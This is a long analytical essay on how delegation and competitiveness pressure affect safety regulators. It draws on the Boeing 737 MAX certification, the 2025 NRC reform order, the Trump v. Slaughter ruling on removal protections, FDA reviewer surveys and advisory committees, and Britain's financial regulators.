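Supporters of delegation mostly argued that it saved time. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The FAA set up a committee, co-chaired by FAA and Boeing representatives, and acted on its advice to expand delegation. The FAA later reorganised its certification staff, hoping to manage safety risks better and make approvals faster and more predictable.

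Industry groups and their allies in Congress also argued that slow certification put American manufacturers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. In October 2018 Congress told the FAA to fully delegate to each company the functions listed in its approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The first MAX crash happened three weeks later, so this law can't have affected the plane's certification. The official reasons for the earlier growth in delegation had more to do with delay and staffing than with foreign rivals.

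In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff objected, warning the agency that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always make the right finding and that later audits were unlikely to catch unsafe features. Union members had jobs to protect, but the warning was specific, and it came a month before the FAA certified the MAX, which gave the agency time to act on it.

### The race with Airbus

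The evidence that competition affected Boeing's own decisions is much stronger. In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's European rival, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737 and that it would probably design a new small airliner instead.

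That spring the head of American Airlines told Boeing that his company was about to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. In July American ordered 260 from Airbus, but also promised to buy 100 737s with new engines. Boeing launched the MAX in August. One analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion and a new design about $10 billion.

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It also looked for savings in testing, and in 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from its planned testing of the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours from work in its engineering simulator. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called the clock an "excitement generator" and said staff still had to be thorough.

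The FAA openly relaxed one requirement. Airliners designed since 1982 commonly have a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. That decision may have been reasonable for an aircraft that thousands of pilots already knew how to fly, but the committee thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

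### What the FAA didn't know about the software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

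The committee used Boeing's internal records to reconstruct what the company knew and what it told the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of the test told the FAA. |
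| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new could bring "greater certification and training impact". | A representative agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA. |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. | The representative didn't pass on the concern. |
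| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. | FAA test pilots knew, but the FAA offices for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing learned of it only after the first crash. |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing found no breach of the requirements and made minor changes. | The representative didn't pass on the concern. |

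Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will react to such a fault within four seconds. In the 2012 test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than twice as long, but no rule required Boeing to share the result.

Within hours of approving the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In 2020 a Boeing lawyer defended the 2013 meeting, pointing out that staff had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, they had agreed to use it only internally.

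The FAA shared the fault with Boeing, because its test pilots also failed to tell their colleagues about the redesign. No single office at the agency was in charge of the whole certification. The FAA had also delegated much of the work through which it could have learned of the redesign itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent, including safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept for its own staff.

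### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power.

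A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began to give false readings after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people.

Poor maintenance and record-keeping contributed to the first crash. But sensors fail at well-run airlines too, and a manufacturer has to design for that. The pilots' original manual also didn't describe MCAS, so the first crew had to deal with a system they had no reason to know existed.

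### When managers overruled specialists

Most FAA specialists couldn't object to the final version of MCAS because they didn't know about it. In other cases, specialists knew about a danger but managers overruled them.

One dispute was over whether the cable that moves the 737's rudder was too exposed to fragments from an exploding engine. In 1989 such fragments cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died in the crash. The FAA later let an earlier version of the 737 keep its cable layout, but warned Boeing in 1997 that new engines would require another review. When Boeing fitted new engines to the MAX, a large group of FAA specialists and a safety review panel thought the cable was too exposed, but senior managers approved it. The cable played no part in either MAX crash, and engines rarely break up in this way, so the plane's record so far doesn't show who was right.

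The specialists have a stronger case on the Boeing 787's batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in steel in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a container. Delegation let managers avoid ruling on a specialist's objection, so nobody at the FAA had to explain in writing why it was wrong.

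### How Boeing and the FAA replied

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules, and they were probably right. After the first crash, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing analyzed MCAS in detail itself for the first time. In a draft report in February 2019, the office identified no violations but questioned some assumptions, including how quickly pilots would react.

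The FAA may not have caught the problem even if it had kept the work. The international panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have seen the danger if they had known all the details. But when FAA staff looked closely at the software, after 189 people had died, they still found that it met the requirements. The review standard was inadequate as well as the reviewer, because it allowed a company to assume that pilots would react in four seconds without testing whether real pilots could.

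In February 2021, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in its audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress on reform, Shepardson (2021) reported in *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*.

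The pressure continued after the crashes. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman was a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests. The two committees had chairmen from different parties, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan.

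Boeing changed MCAS so that it uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. In January 2020, the company also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had spent years trying to avoid.

The FAA's best defence was its overall safety record. Dan Elwell, its acting head, told foreign regulators in May 2019 that American airlines had operated 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death. Delegation grew over much of that period, so it clearly didn't make flying in America dangerous. But the figure leaves out the MAX deaths, which were on foreign airlines. Counting deaths on American-designed aircraft would better test how well the FAA certifies them.

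### The 2020 reform law and what came after

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act grew out of the House investigation and had support from both parties, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021).

Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without direct pilot input. The FAA must approve each company representative, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond. These changes address what went wrong with MCAS quite closely, but the basic conflict of interest remains because manufacturers still employ the representatives.

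In September 2025 the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over this job in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Returning this work to Boeing could let a manufacturing defect through, but it doesn't bring back the arrangement that failed with MCAS, where the flaw was in the design.

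### What crash investigators could prove

The House investigators had accident reports from Indonesia and Ethiopia, an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and interviews with the managers who ran the MAX program. With this evidence, they could trace the decision to play down MCAS to a documented wish to avoid certification and training costs, and the deaths to the way MCAS worked. But they couldn't tell how many delegated reviews had gone well, and could only estimate what a fuller FAA review would have found.

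Nobody can yet trace the nuclear reforms to a good or bad outcome. The evidence consists of orders, rules, departures and accounts from officials, many of them anonymous. It can show that reviewers have less time or protection than before, but not whether the NRC will license a dangerous reactor as a result.

### The nuclear order of May 2025

In the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the "domestic and geopolitical costs" of its caution. He said that nuclear energy could free America from dependence on rival countries, and promised "lasting American dominance in the global nuclear energy market". The order makes several large changes:

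- **Deadlines.** The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The clock stops only if the applicant is at fault, and caps on the hourly fees it charges give the NRC a financial reason to finish on time.
- **Rules.** The NRC must revise all its regulations and guidance. It had nine months to propose the changes and until 23 November 2026 to finish them.
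- **Benefits.** Its licensing decisions must take account of what nuclear power does for the economy and national security, alongside safety, health and the environment.
- **Radiation.** It must reconsider the assumption that any dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size, and the related principle that plants keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable".
- **Staff and advisers.** It must cut staff overall, though licensing teams may grow. It must also reduce its independent committee of reactor safety experts to the minimum that the law allows.

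The deadline is stricter than those for drugs, because FDA reviewers who had doubts about a voucher product could take more time. If the NRC's final rules follow the order, a reviewer who finds a new hazard in month 17 will get extra time only if the delay is the applicant's fault. The NRC could still refuse the licence, but the order also requires rules that let a "reasonably diligent applicant" succeed in the time available.

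The instruction on benefits adds the competitiveness term *C* to the approval rule without specifying its size or requiring reviewers to record their risk estimate first.

The change to the radiation rules could affect the review standard most directly. If regulators decided that doses below some threshold were harmless, a design with less shielding could pass. The order calls the current model unscientific. The effects of very small doses are hard to detect against the normal rate of cancer, so honest disagreement is possible. But in January 2026, before the NRC had settled the matter, the Department of Energy dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle from its own rules, partly to advance its discussions with the NRC, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026).

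### Where the reformers are right

The NRC's commissioners have been slow to vote on policies and rules from their staff. Stein calculates in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that these votes have taken an average of 270 days since 2019. The commissioners' own procedures allow 18 to 60 days, a standard they met in only a fifth of cases. A rule on emergency planning for advanced reactors waited more than 18 months for a vote. The staff had already finished their technical review before these waits began, so faster votes would not reduce safety.

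The order's main historical claim is weaker. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and the regulator is to blame. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Camacho that cheap natural gas and a lack of financing explain the shortage of new plants. Judi Greenwald, who runs a think tank that supports advanced reactors, said the NRC was already getting faster before the order. The reforms will help test these explanations, because if licences come quickly and companies still don't build, regulation can't have been the main obstacle.

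Congress had already ordered some of the changes. A 2019 law required the NRC to write licensing rules for new kinds of reactor by the end of 2027. A 2024 law required it to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The president therefore built on an existing duty when he told the NRC to facilitate nuclear power. Even so, he moved the agency closer to both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate those two jobs.

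The NRC completed Part 53, its rules for new reactors, in March 2026. Its older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a different design had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for it. Under Part 53, applicants can use risk analysis to show how their design meets the safety standards, and security requirements vary with the hazard. In 2023 the NRC estimated that the new approach would save a single applicant and the agency a combined $53.6 million to $68.2 million, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

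Part 53 is a sound correction of an outdated rule, and competitiveness didn't cause it. The NRC had been working on it for more than five years, and public comments closed in February 2025, three months before the president's order. The order may have hurried the final version, which came well over a year before the legal deadline. The NRC planned to publish the rule on 3 April 2026 and have it take effect 30 days later. Officials expected approvals under it to take 18 months or less, so reviewers may be able to meet the order's deadline for approving some designs without being less careful.

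### Reactors that other departments have already approved

The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can authorise reactors for their own purposes. The order requires the NRC to create a faster route for designs that either department has tested and that have worked safely. NRC reviewers would look only at risks from the new commercial use and would not reopen those the department had already dealt with. As with the other rules, a proposal was due by 23 February 2026 and a final version by 23 November.

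This could save a lot of duplicate work. A reactor that has run safely for a year provides better evidence than a computer model, and a second team gains little by repeating a good analysis. The danger is that the first department may not have examined all the risks of commercial use. A test reactor may run briefly at a remote site, while a commercial one may run for decades near a town. The NRC would have to judge which risks were the same.

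The plan became controversial after a meeting in June 2025. David Wright, then chairman of the NRC, told a Senate committee that Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, had talked about the NRC more or less rubber-stamping what the two departments approved. Wright testified that he replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC."

Accounts of the remark differ. Stein attributes it to the NRC's representative from the Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting team. An anonymous source told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen had proposed having NRC staff join the Energy Department's reviews so both agencies could work at the same time. A transcript or notes from the meeting would show what Cohen said.

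NRC staff issued guidance in January 2026 that looks more like the second version. NRC reviewers can follow a developer's work with either department, ask questions and give feedback on safety before the company applies for a commercial licence. The departments decide whether to authorise a reactor for their own use, and the NRC remains the commercial regulator. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman and a critic of the White House's role, called the guidance a "good thing". He thought the real test would come when the NRC considered a design that another department had already approved.

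The Energy Department's role as a reviewer also raises doubts. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One participant pointed out that the NRC publishes applicants' reports and its own questions, while the Energy Department doesn't publish the equivalent and can change its procedures at any time. The same person said the department had needed NRC staff to help with its reviews. An approval that relies on the NRC's experts may be technically sound, but the NRC shouldn't treat it as an independent opinion.

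### Who controls the NRC

In February 2025 another presidential order required independent agencies to send important draft rules to the White House. The public now sees an NRC draft only after the White House has agreed to it, and the NRC told Camacho that the president decides if the two can't agree. White House review has sometimes slowed reform. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

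In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted lighter regulation, resigned that summer. She cited family reasons, but people who had spoken to her told Camacho that she was protesting or expected the president to fire her. The NRC also fired its top career manager, and its chief lawyer resigned. The new chief lawyer came from the Department of Energy and joined Cohen on a committee that recommends changes to the NRC.

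By February 2026 the NRC had lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year. About a third of those who left took government buyouts, and the rest resigned or lost their jobs. An 18-month deadline is harder to meet safely with fewer experienced reviewers, especially when many of the designs are new. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. Two Energy Department officials said that the cost-cutting team's representative had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item.

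Stein argues that the NRC has never been fully independent of politicians, since presidents choose its members and Congress can overrule its policies. Stein puts more weight on the checks inside the agency. Its staff write their own safety evaluations and can force a review of a disputed finding through a dissent channel, which Stein considers slow but useful. The outside experts on the NRC's reactor safety committee then give a separate opinion in public.

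On this view, a commissioner's dismissal matters less than whether reviewers can still write down what they find. But Bowen and Ponangi heard former officials say they expected staff to become more cautious if they thought commissioners who supported them could be dismissed. The order also directly weakens one of Stein's internal checks by telling the expert committee to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. That may be a sensible use of experts' time, but it could exclude problems like the 737's rudder cable, an old design that became a concern only when Boeing changed the engines near it.

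### A trusted regulator as an export advantage

The president wants to sell American reactors abroad in competition with China and Russia. Several of the former officials thought weakening the NRC would make this harder. One had visited other countries for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, and said American officials there began by asking whether the local regulator was truly independent. Foreign regulators had also asked the NRC to help them gain more authority. The State Department relies on the NRC when it helps new buyers set up their own safety agencies, so the NRC's help is part of what America offers them.

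Carpenter and his co-authors made the same argument about drugs, which buyers trust more because a strict agency has approved them. The former officials' argument is plausible because a buyer can't easily inspect a reactor design for itself. However, the officials had an obvious loyalty to the NRC, and a country choosing a reactor also cares about price, financing and diplomatic ties. The order itself lists keeping America's "leading reputation for nuclear safety" among its goals.

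They also pointed to Japan, where engineers at the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi knew that a 16-metre tsunami was possible. The regulator had not acted on the risk when a tsunami caused the 2011 disaster. Japan then had to build a stronger regulator to regain public trust, and still needed years to restart even a quarter of its reactors. The country lost far more electricity from the shutdown than it would have lost through stricter review.

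Boeing's experience is the clearest evidence that a company can lose a competitive advantage this way. Re-engining the 737 was expected to save about $7 billion compared with a new design, but by early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. The FAA also lost standing. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did, although regulators normally wait for the country that certified an aircraft to act. An early sign of the NRC losing standing would be a foreign regulator repeating a safety analysis that it used to accept from the NRC.

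## Surveys, audits and court rulings on what protects reviewers

When the president dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC in June 2025, the law listed inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner. A 1935 Supreme Court precedent suggested that a president needed one of these grounds. The court overturned that precedent a year after the dismissal.

### Protection from dismissal

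The 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, began when President Franklin Roosevelt fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without giving a legal cause. The court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that Congress could limit the president's power to remove commissioners because the commission's work was mostly like that of a court or a legislature. Congress used such "for-cause" rules at dozens of agencies run by boards, on the theory that officials can make unpopular decisions more easily if they won't lose their jobs over them.

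President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. The majority also doubted that *Humphrey's Executor* had produced government by experts, and thought that officials freed from the president's control often just became more dependent on Congress.

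On the same day, the court upheld limits on removing governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and left open whether similar limits stand for some specialised courts. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions without cause. The court treated writing binding rules and deciding cases as executive work. The NRC does both, so its commissioners have almost certainly lost their removal protection.

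Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a majority large enough to need votes from the minority party. A president could still stop the commission's work by dismissing its members, but that would block approvals as well as refusals, so a president who wanted faster licensing would have a reason not to do it.

The ruling changes less for the other regulators in these cases. The heads of the FDA, the EPA and the FAA already had no for-cause protection, and the FCC's statute sets fixed terms for its members without expressly limiting their removal. The specialists who review applications rely on civil service law for protection, which allows dismissal only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service".

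Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the ruling is best read as leaving that law in place. The court did not overrule an older case that let Congress protect lower-ranking officials. But Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates" without excluding ordinary staff, whom the court had excluded in some earlier cases. The administration can use that wording to defend more dismissals.

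Delay can also weaken civil service protection. Dismissed employees must first take their case to a three-member federal board, which has held that it can't constitutionally apply the protections to certain staff. A judge who found that the administration had unlawfully fired thousands of recent recruits still refused to reinstate them, partly because they had found other jobs.

Federal employees seem to have lost much of their confidence in these protections before the court ruled. Bednar compares two surveys. In 2024, 72 percent of respondents believed they could report a violation of law without fear of reprisal, while in 2025 only 22.5 percent were confident they could do so without retaliation. The surveys used different wording and samples, so the true fall may be smaller, but a gap of almost 50 points is hard to explain by wording alone. The civil service statute was still in force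 in 2025, so its value to staff seems to depend on whether they expect anyone to enforce it.

### Dissent channels and whistleblower law

In 2016 the director of the FDA's drug centre overruled the scientific team to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. A senior FDA official appealed the decision through a dissent channel. The commissioner let the approval stand, but the FDA published both sides' written arguments.

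Whistleblower law is meant to stop managers from punishing reviewers who report wrongdoing, but in the EPA chemical cases the inspector general took years to confirm retaliation.

Staff surveys give some idea of how often reviewers need this protection. The most useful one is in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), an inquiry requested by the director of the FDA's drug centre. The inspectors invited an estimated 846 reviewers and managers to take part, and 401 (47 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 21 percent said their workplace allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all. The inspectors thought deadlines might discourage disputes, because disputes slow reviews down.

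The inspectors' report emphasised that 78 percent of respondents were confident in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs worked. Fewer, 64 percent, were confident in its decisions on safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against political interference in science, and PEER later obtained the full results. According to Fox News' *Survey*, 63 of the 360 people who answered a question about pressure (18 percent) said they had been under pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. MDedge reported that only 17 percent thought the agency had adequate procedures for scientific disagreements.

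These results are compatible, since a reviewer can trust most of the agency's decisions and still remember one bad case. The question about pressure also covered a reviewer's whole time at the agency, and respondents may have counted a supervisor's legitimate disagreement as pressure.

The missing replies matter more. If none of the 486 people who didn't answer the question had felt pressure, the true share would be 7 percent. If all of them had, it would be 65 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about those people. Aggrieved staff may have been keener to reply, but the FDA hosted the survey on its internal network, and the inspectors acknowledged that some people may have stayed away for fear of being identified.

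The Union of Concerned Scientists' own surveys have a worse version of this problem. In 2006 it sent questionnaires to 5,918 FDA scientists and received 997 replies, about 17 percent. Nearly a fifth of those who replied said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions. In 2018 the group surveyed more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies, and fewer than 7 percent replied. Scientists who had experienced interference were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire from a group known for exposing it. The surveys are therefore good evidence that interference happens, but not a reliable measure of how common it is.

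An agency could learn more by asking all its staff the same questions every year. If the response rate stayed steady, a sudden change in the answers would be informative even if each year's results were biased. The inspectors also recommended that the FDA re-examine recent reviews to see whether staff had been able to work in enough depth. This would test the work directly, while a survey only measures how staff felt about it.

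### Outside advisers

The FDA's committees of outside experts meet and vote in public, so a manager who wants to overrule the agency's scientists may also have to overrule these experts publicly.

Two studies have seemingly conflicting findings on whether the FDA is usually stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees when it departs from their advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) examined 376 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from 22 percent of the votes, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 88 percent of the votes, and when it departed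 from them, it mostly approved drugs its advisers had opposed.

Much of the difference arises because the earlier study followed each vote for only a year, while Daval and his co-authors also checked what had happened by November 2022. Their figures for new drugs show how the pattern reversed.

| FDA departures from votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers in favour, drug not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
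| Advisers against, drug approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

When the FDA and its advisers disagreed in the first year, the FDA was usually the more cautious. It later approved most of the drugs it had held back, along with some that its advisers had opposed. The median wait for approval after a negative vote was 700 days, long enough for companies to produce new evidence. Many of these approvals therefore did not really overrule the advisers. But the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review the new evidence.

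The FDA was less cautious about drugs already on sale. BioWorld reported that the agency departed from 48 percent of the advisory committees' votes on safety, mostly by not taking the action they had recommended. The agency may need more evidence than its advisers do before making any change, whether approving a drug or adding a warning to one.

Close agreement between advisers and the FDA doesn't prove that the advisers influence its decisions. They may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, and the FDA chooses the questions and many of the advisers. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* looked at members the agency had appointed for a single meeting, who held half the seats. The majority view among them matched the FDA's later action in 87.5 percent of meetings, compared with 80.7 percent for permanent members. The difference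 could be due to chance, so the study gives little support to the suspicion that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it.

An agency can avoid unwelcome advice by not consulting its advisory committees. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share of newly approved drugs reviewed by a committee fell from 59 percent to 6 percent in the decade to 2021. The decline had started earlier. The health department's inspectors found that 60 percent of priority drugs approved in 1998 had a committee meeting, compared with 30 percent in 2001, although the second figure covers only ten drugs. Managers told the inspectors that the deadlines left little time for meetings.

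The FDA held 14 advisory meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count of seven from the investment bank Jefferies, which probably covered a narrower set of products. The FDA departed from the advice in three of those seven meetings, or 43 percent, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024. If the earlier rate still held, three or more departures in seven meetings would happen by chance about one time in eleven.

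FDA leaders had reasons for holding fewer meetings. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, called meetings on individual drugs redundant and said they took "a tremendous amount of work", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Some staff had also thought the agency held unnecessary meetings for political cover. But several companies asked for meetings and didn't get them. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting before the FDA cancelled it and then rejected the drug. Outside advice can also protect against false rejection. A public meeting might not have saved the product, but it would have let the company answer the agency's doubts in front of other experts.

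The choice of advisers has become more political. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found that the FDA still hadn't published guidance on financial conflicts of interest, more than 13 years after a law required it. The FDA did enforce the rules in the 17 meetings GAO examined of committees that discuss opioids, excluding members 15 times. But outsiders can't easily check whether it applies the rules consistently.

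Makary also convened "expert panels" on subjects that interested him, and it is unclear how the FDA chose their members or checked them for conflicts. RAPS reported that Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the 2023 study, questioned whether the FDA could lawfully use the panels in place of advisory committees.

### Published reasons

When reviewers sign separate assessments, a manager who disagrees has to explain the difference, which makes an override visible. The EPA's shared drafts did not make overrides visible. A recorded vote does, provided that people vote before they know what their superiors want.

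Agencies also have to publish their reasons in a form the public can use. In 2003 the health department's inspectors looked up 15 new drugs on the FDA's website. The agency had posted the reviewers' evaluations, but it had not posted a summary explaining the overall basis for approval for any of the drugs. The technical documents took an average of 7.6 months to appear. The FDA disclosed almost nothing about drugs it had turned down, partly because its own regulations limited what it could release.

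Under Makary, the FDA began publishing its rejection letters. Public Citizen's *Worst Pills, Best Pills* called this an important step forward but pointed out that the letters give only the agency's view. In November 2026, Liu reported that the FDA seemed to have stopped releasing them (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

The agency has sometimes given its reasons anonymously. In March 2026, a senior FDA official criticised a treatment for Huntington's disease on an administration press call without being named. The official may have been right about the evidence, but nobody could hold that person to the argument later. Holly Fernandez Lynch, the health policy professor who had welcomed the delays to voucher products, told Lawrence that officials should put their names to their reasons or keep quiet.

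When an agency publishes its reviews, reviewers may write less frankly because they know competitors and lawyers will read their work, or they may settle disagreements in conversation before anyone writes them down. The agency can limit this by requiring each specialist to file an assessment before the first meeting with managers.

### Fees and speed targets

Fees can protect reviewers by paying for enough of them. In fiscal 2000, user fees covered $86 million of the $187 million that the FDA's drug centre spent on reviewing applications, and by 2002 they were expected to have paid for about 700 extra staff. The fees came with deadlines, and the centre met 18 of its 20 time goals in 2000. In the inspector general's survey, 58 percent of respondents thought six months was too short for a priority review, while 25 percent thought ten months was too short for a standard one. The gap suggests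 that respondents were judging the particular deadline rather than objecting to any limit.

The extra staff and the deadlines came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, though Olson's work suggests that the added resources were not the only cause. The inspectors proposed keeping the fees but adding a month or two to the deadline when the FDA consulted a committee. Managers would then no longer have to choose between meeting a target and getting outside advice.

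The NRC charges applicants by the hour, with no speed target, so a longer review brings in more money. That protects a reviewer who has another question, but gives the agency little financial reason to stop asking. The fee caps in the president's 2025 order would reverse that incentive. A flat fee that the agency keeps regardless of its decision or how long it takes would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't discourage ordinary slowness.

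Renewing a fee can also reopen the rules, as the chemical industry's case showed. AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises* reports that Makary wanted the next FDA fee agreement to have an "America First" structure. A fee system could therefore favour domestic work without any change to the review standard.

### Duties to promote growth

Britain has tried several versions of a legal duty to consider competitiveness. A law passed in 2000 gave the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, four main objectives, including market confidence and consumer protection. It also required the authority to "have regard to" the country's competitive position. Ministers pressed the authority on competitiveness too. In 2005 Tony Blair, then prime minister, complained in a speech that respectable companies saw the authority as a serious obstacle to business.

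After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority published its own account of why the Royal Bank of Scotland had failed. It admitted that its supervision had been inadequate and described political pressure for a "light touch". Its chairman, Adair Turner, wrote that a tougher approach before the crisis would almost certainly have drawn complaints that it was harming London's competitiveness.

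This is unusually direct testimony from a regulator, but the authority had a motive to share the blame with politicians. The effect of the legal duty is also hard to separate from that of the ministers' speeches. Banks also failed in the United States, where supervisors had no equivalent duty, so the duty can't be the whole explanation. Parliament dropped the duty when it replaced the authority in 2013.

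In 2023 Parliament brought competitiveness back in a stronger form, as a secondary objective. The two successor regulators must now advance the economy's international competitiveness and its medium- to long-term growth, as far as they reasonably can while pursuing their main objectives. A regulator must show progress towards an objective, whereas it can satisfy a duty to "have regard" just by considering the matter. Because the objective is secondary, a supervisor still has a legal reason to refuse something unsafe.

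The first visible results are changes in rules rather than in outcomes. In July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two successors, loosened its rules for companies that sell shares in London, including by dropping the requirement for a shareholder vote on many large transactions. It said the new rules would allow more risk and that it accepted this for the sake of growth. It thereby openly set the competitiveness term in the approval rule for a whole class of decisions.

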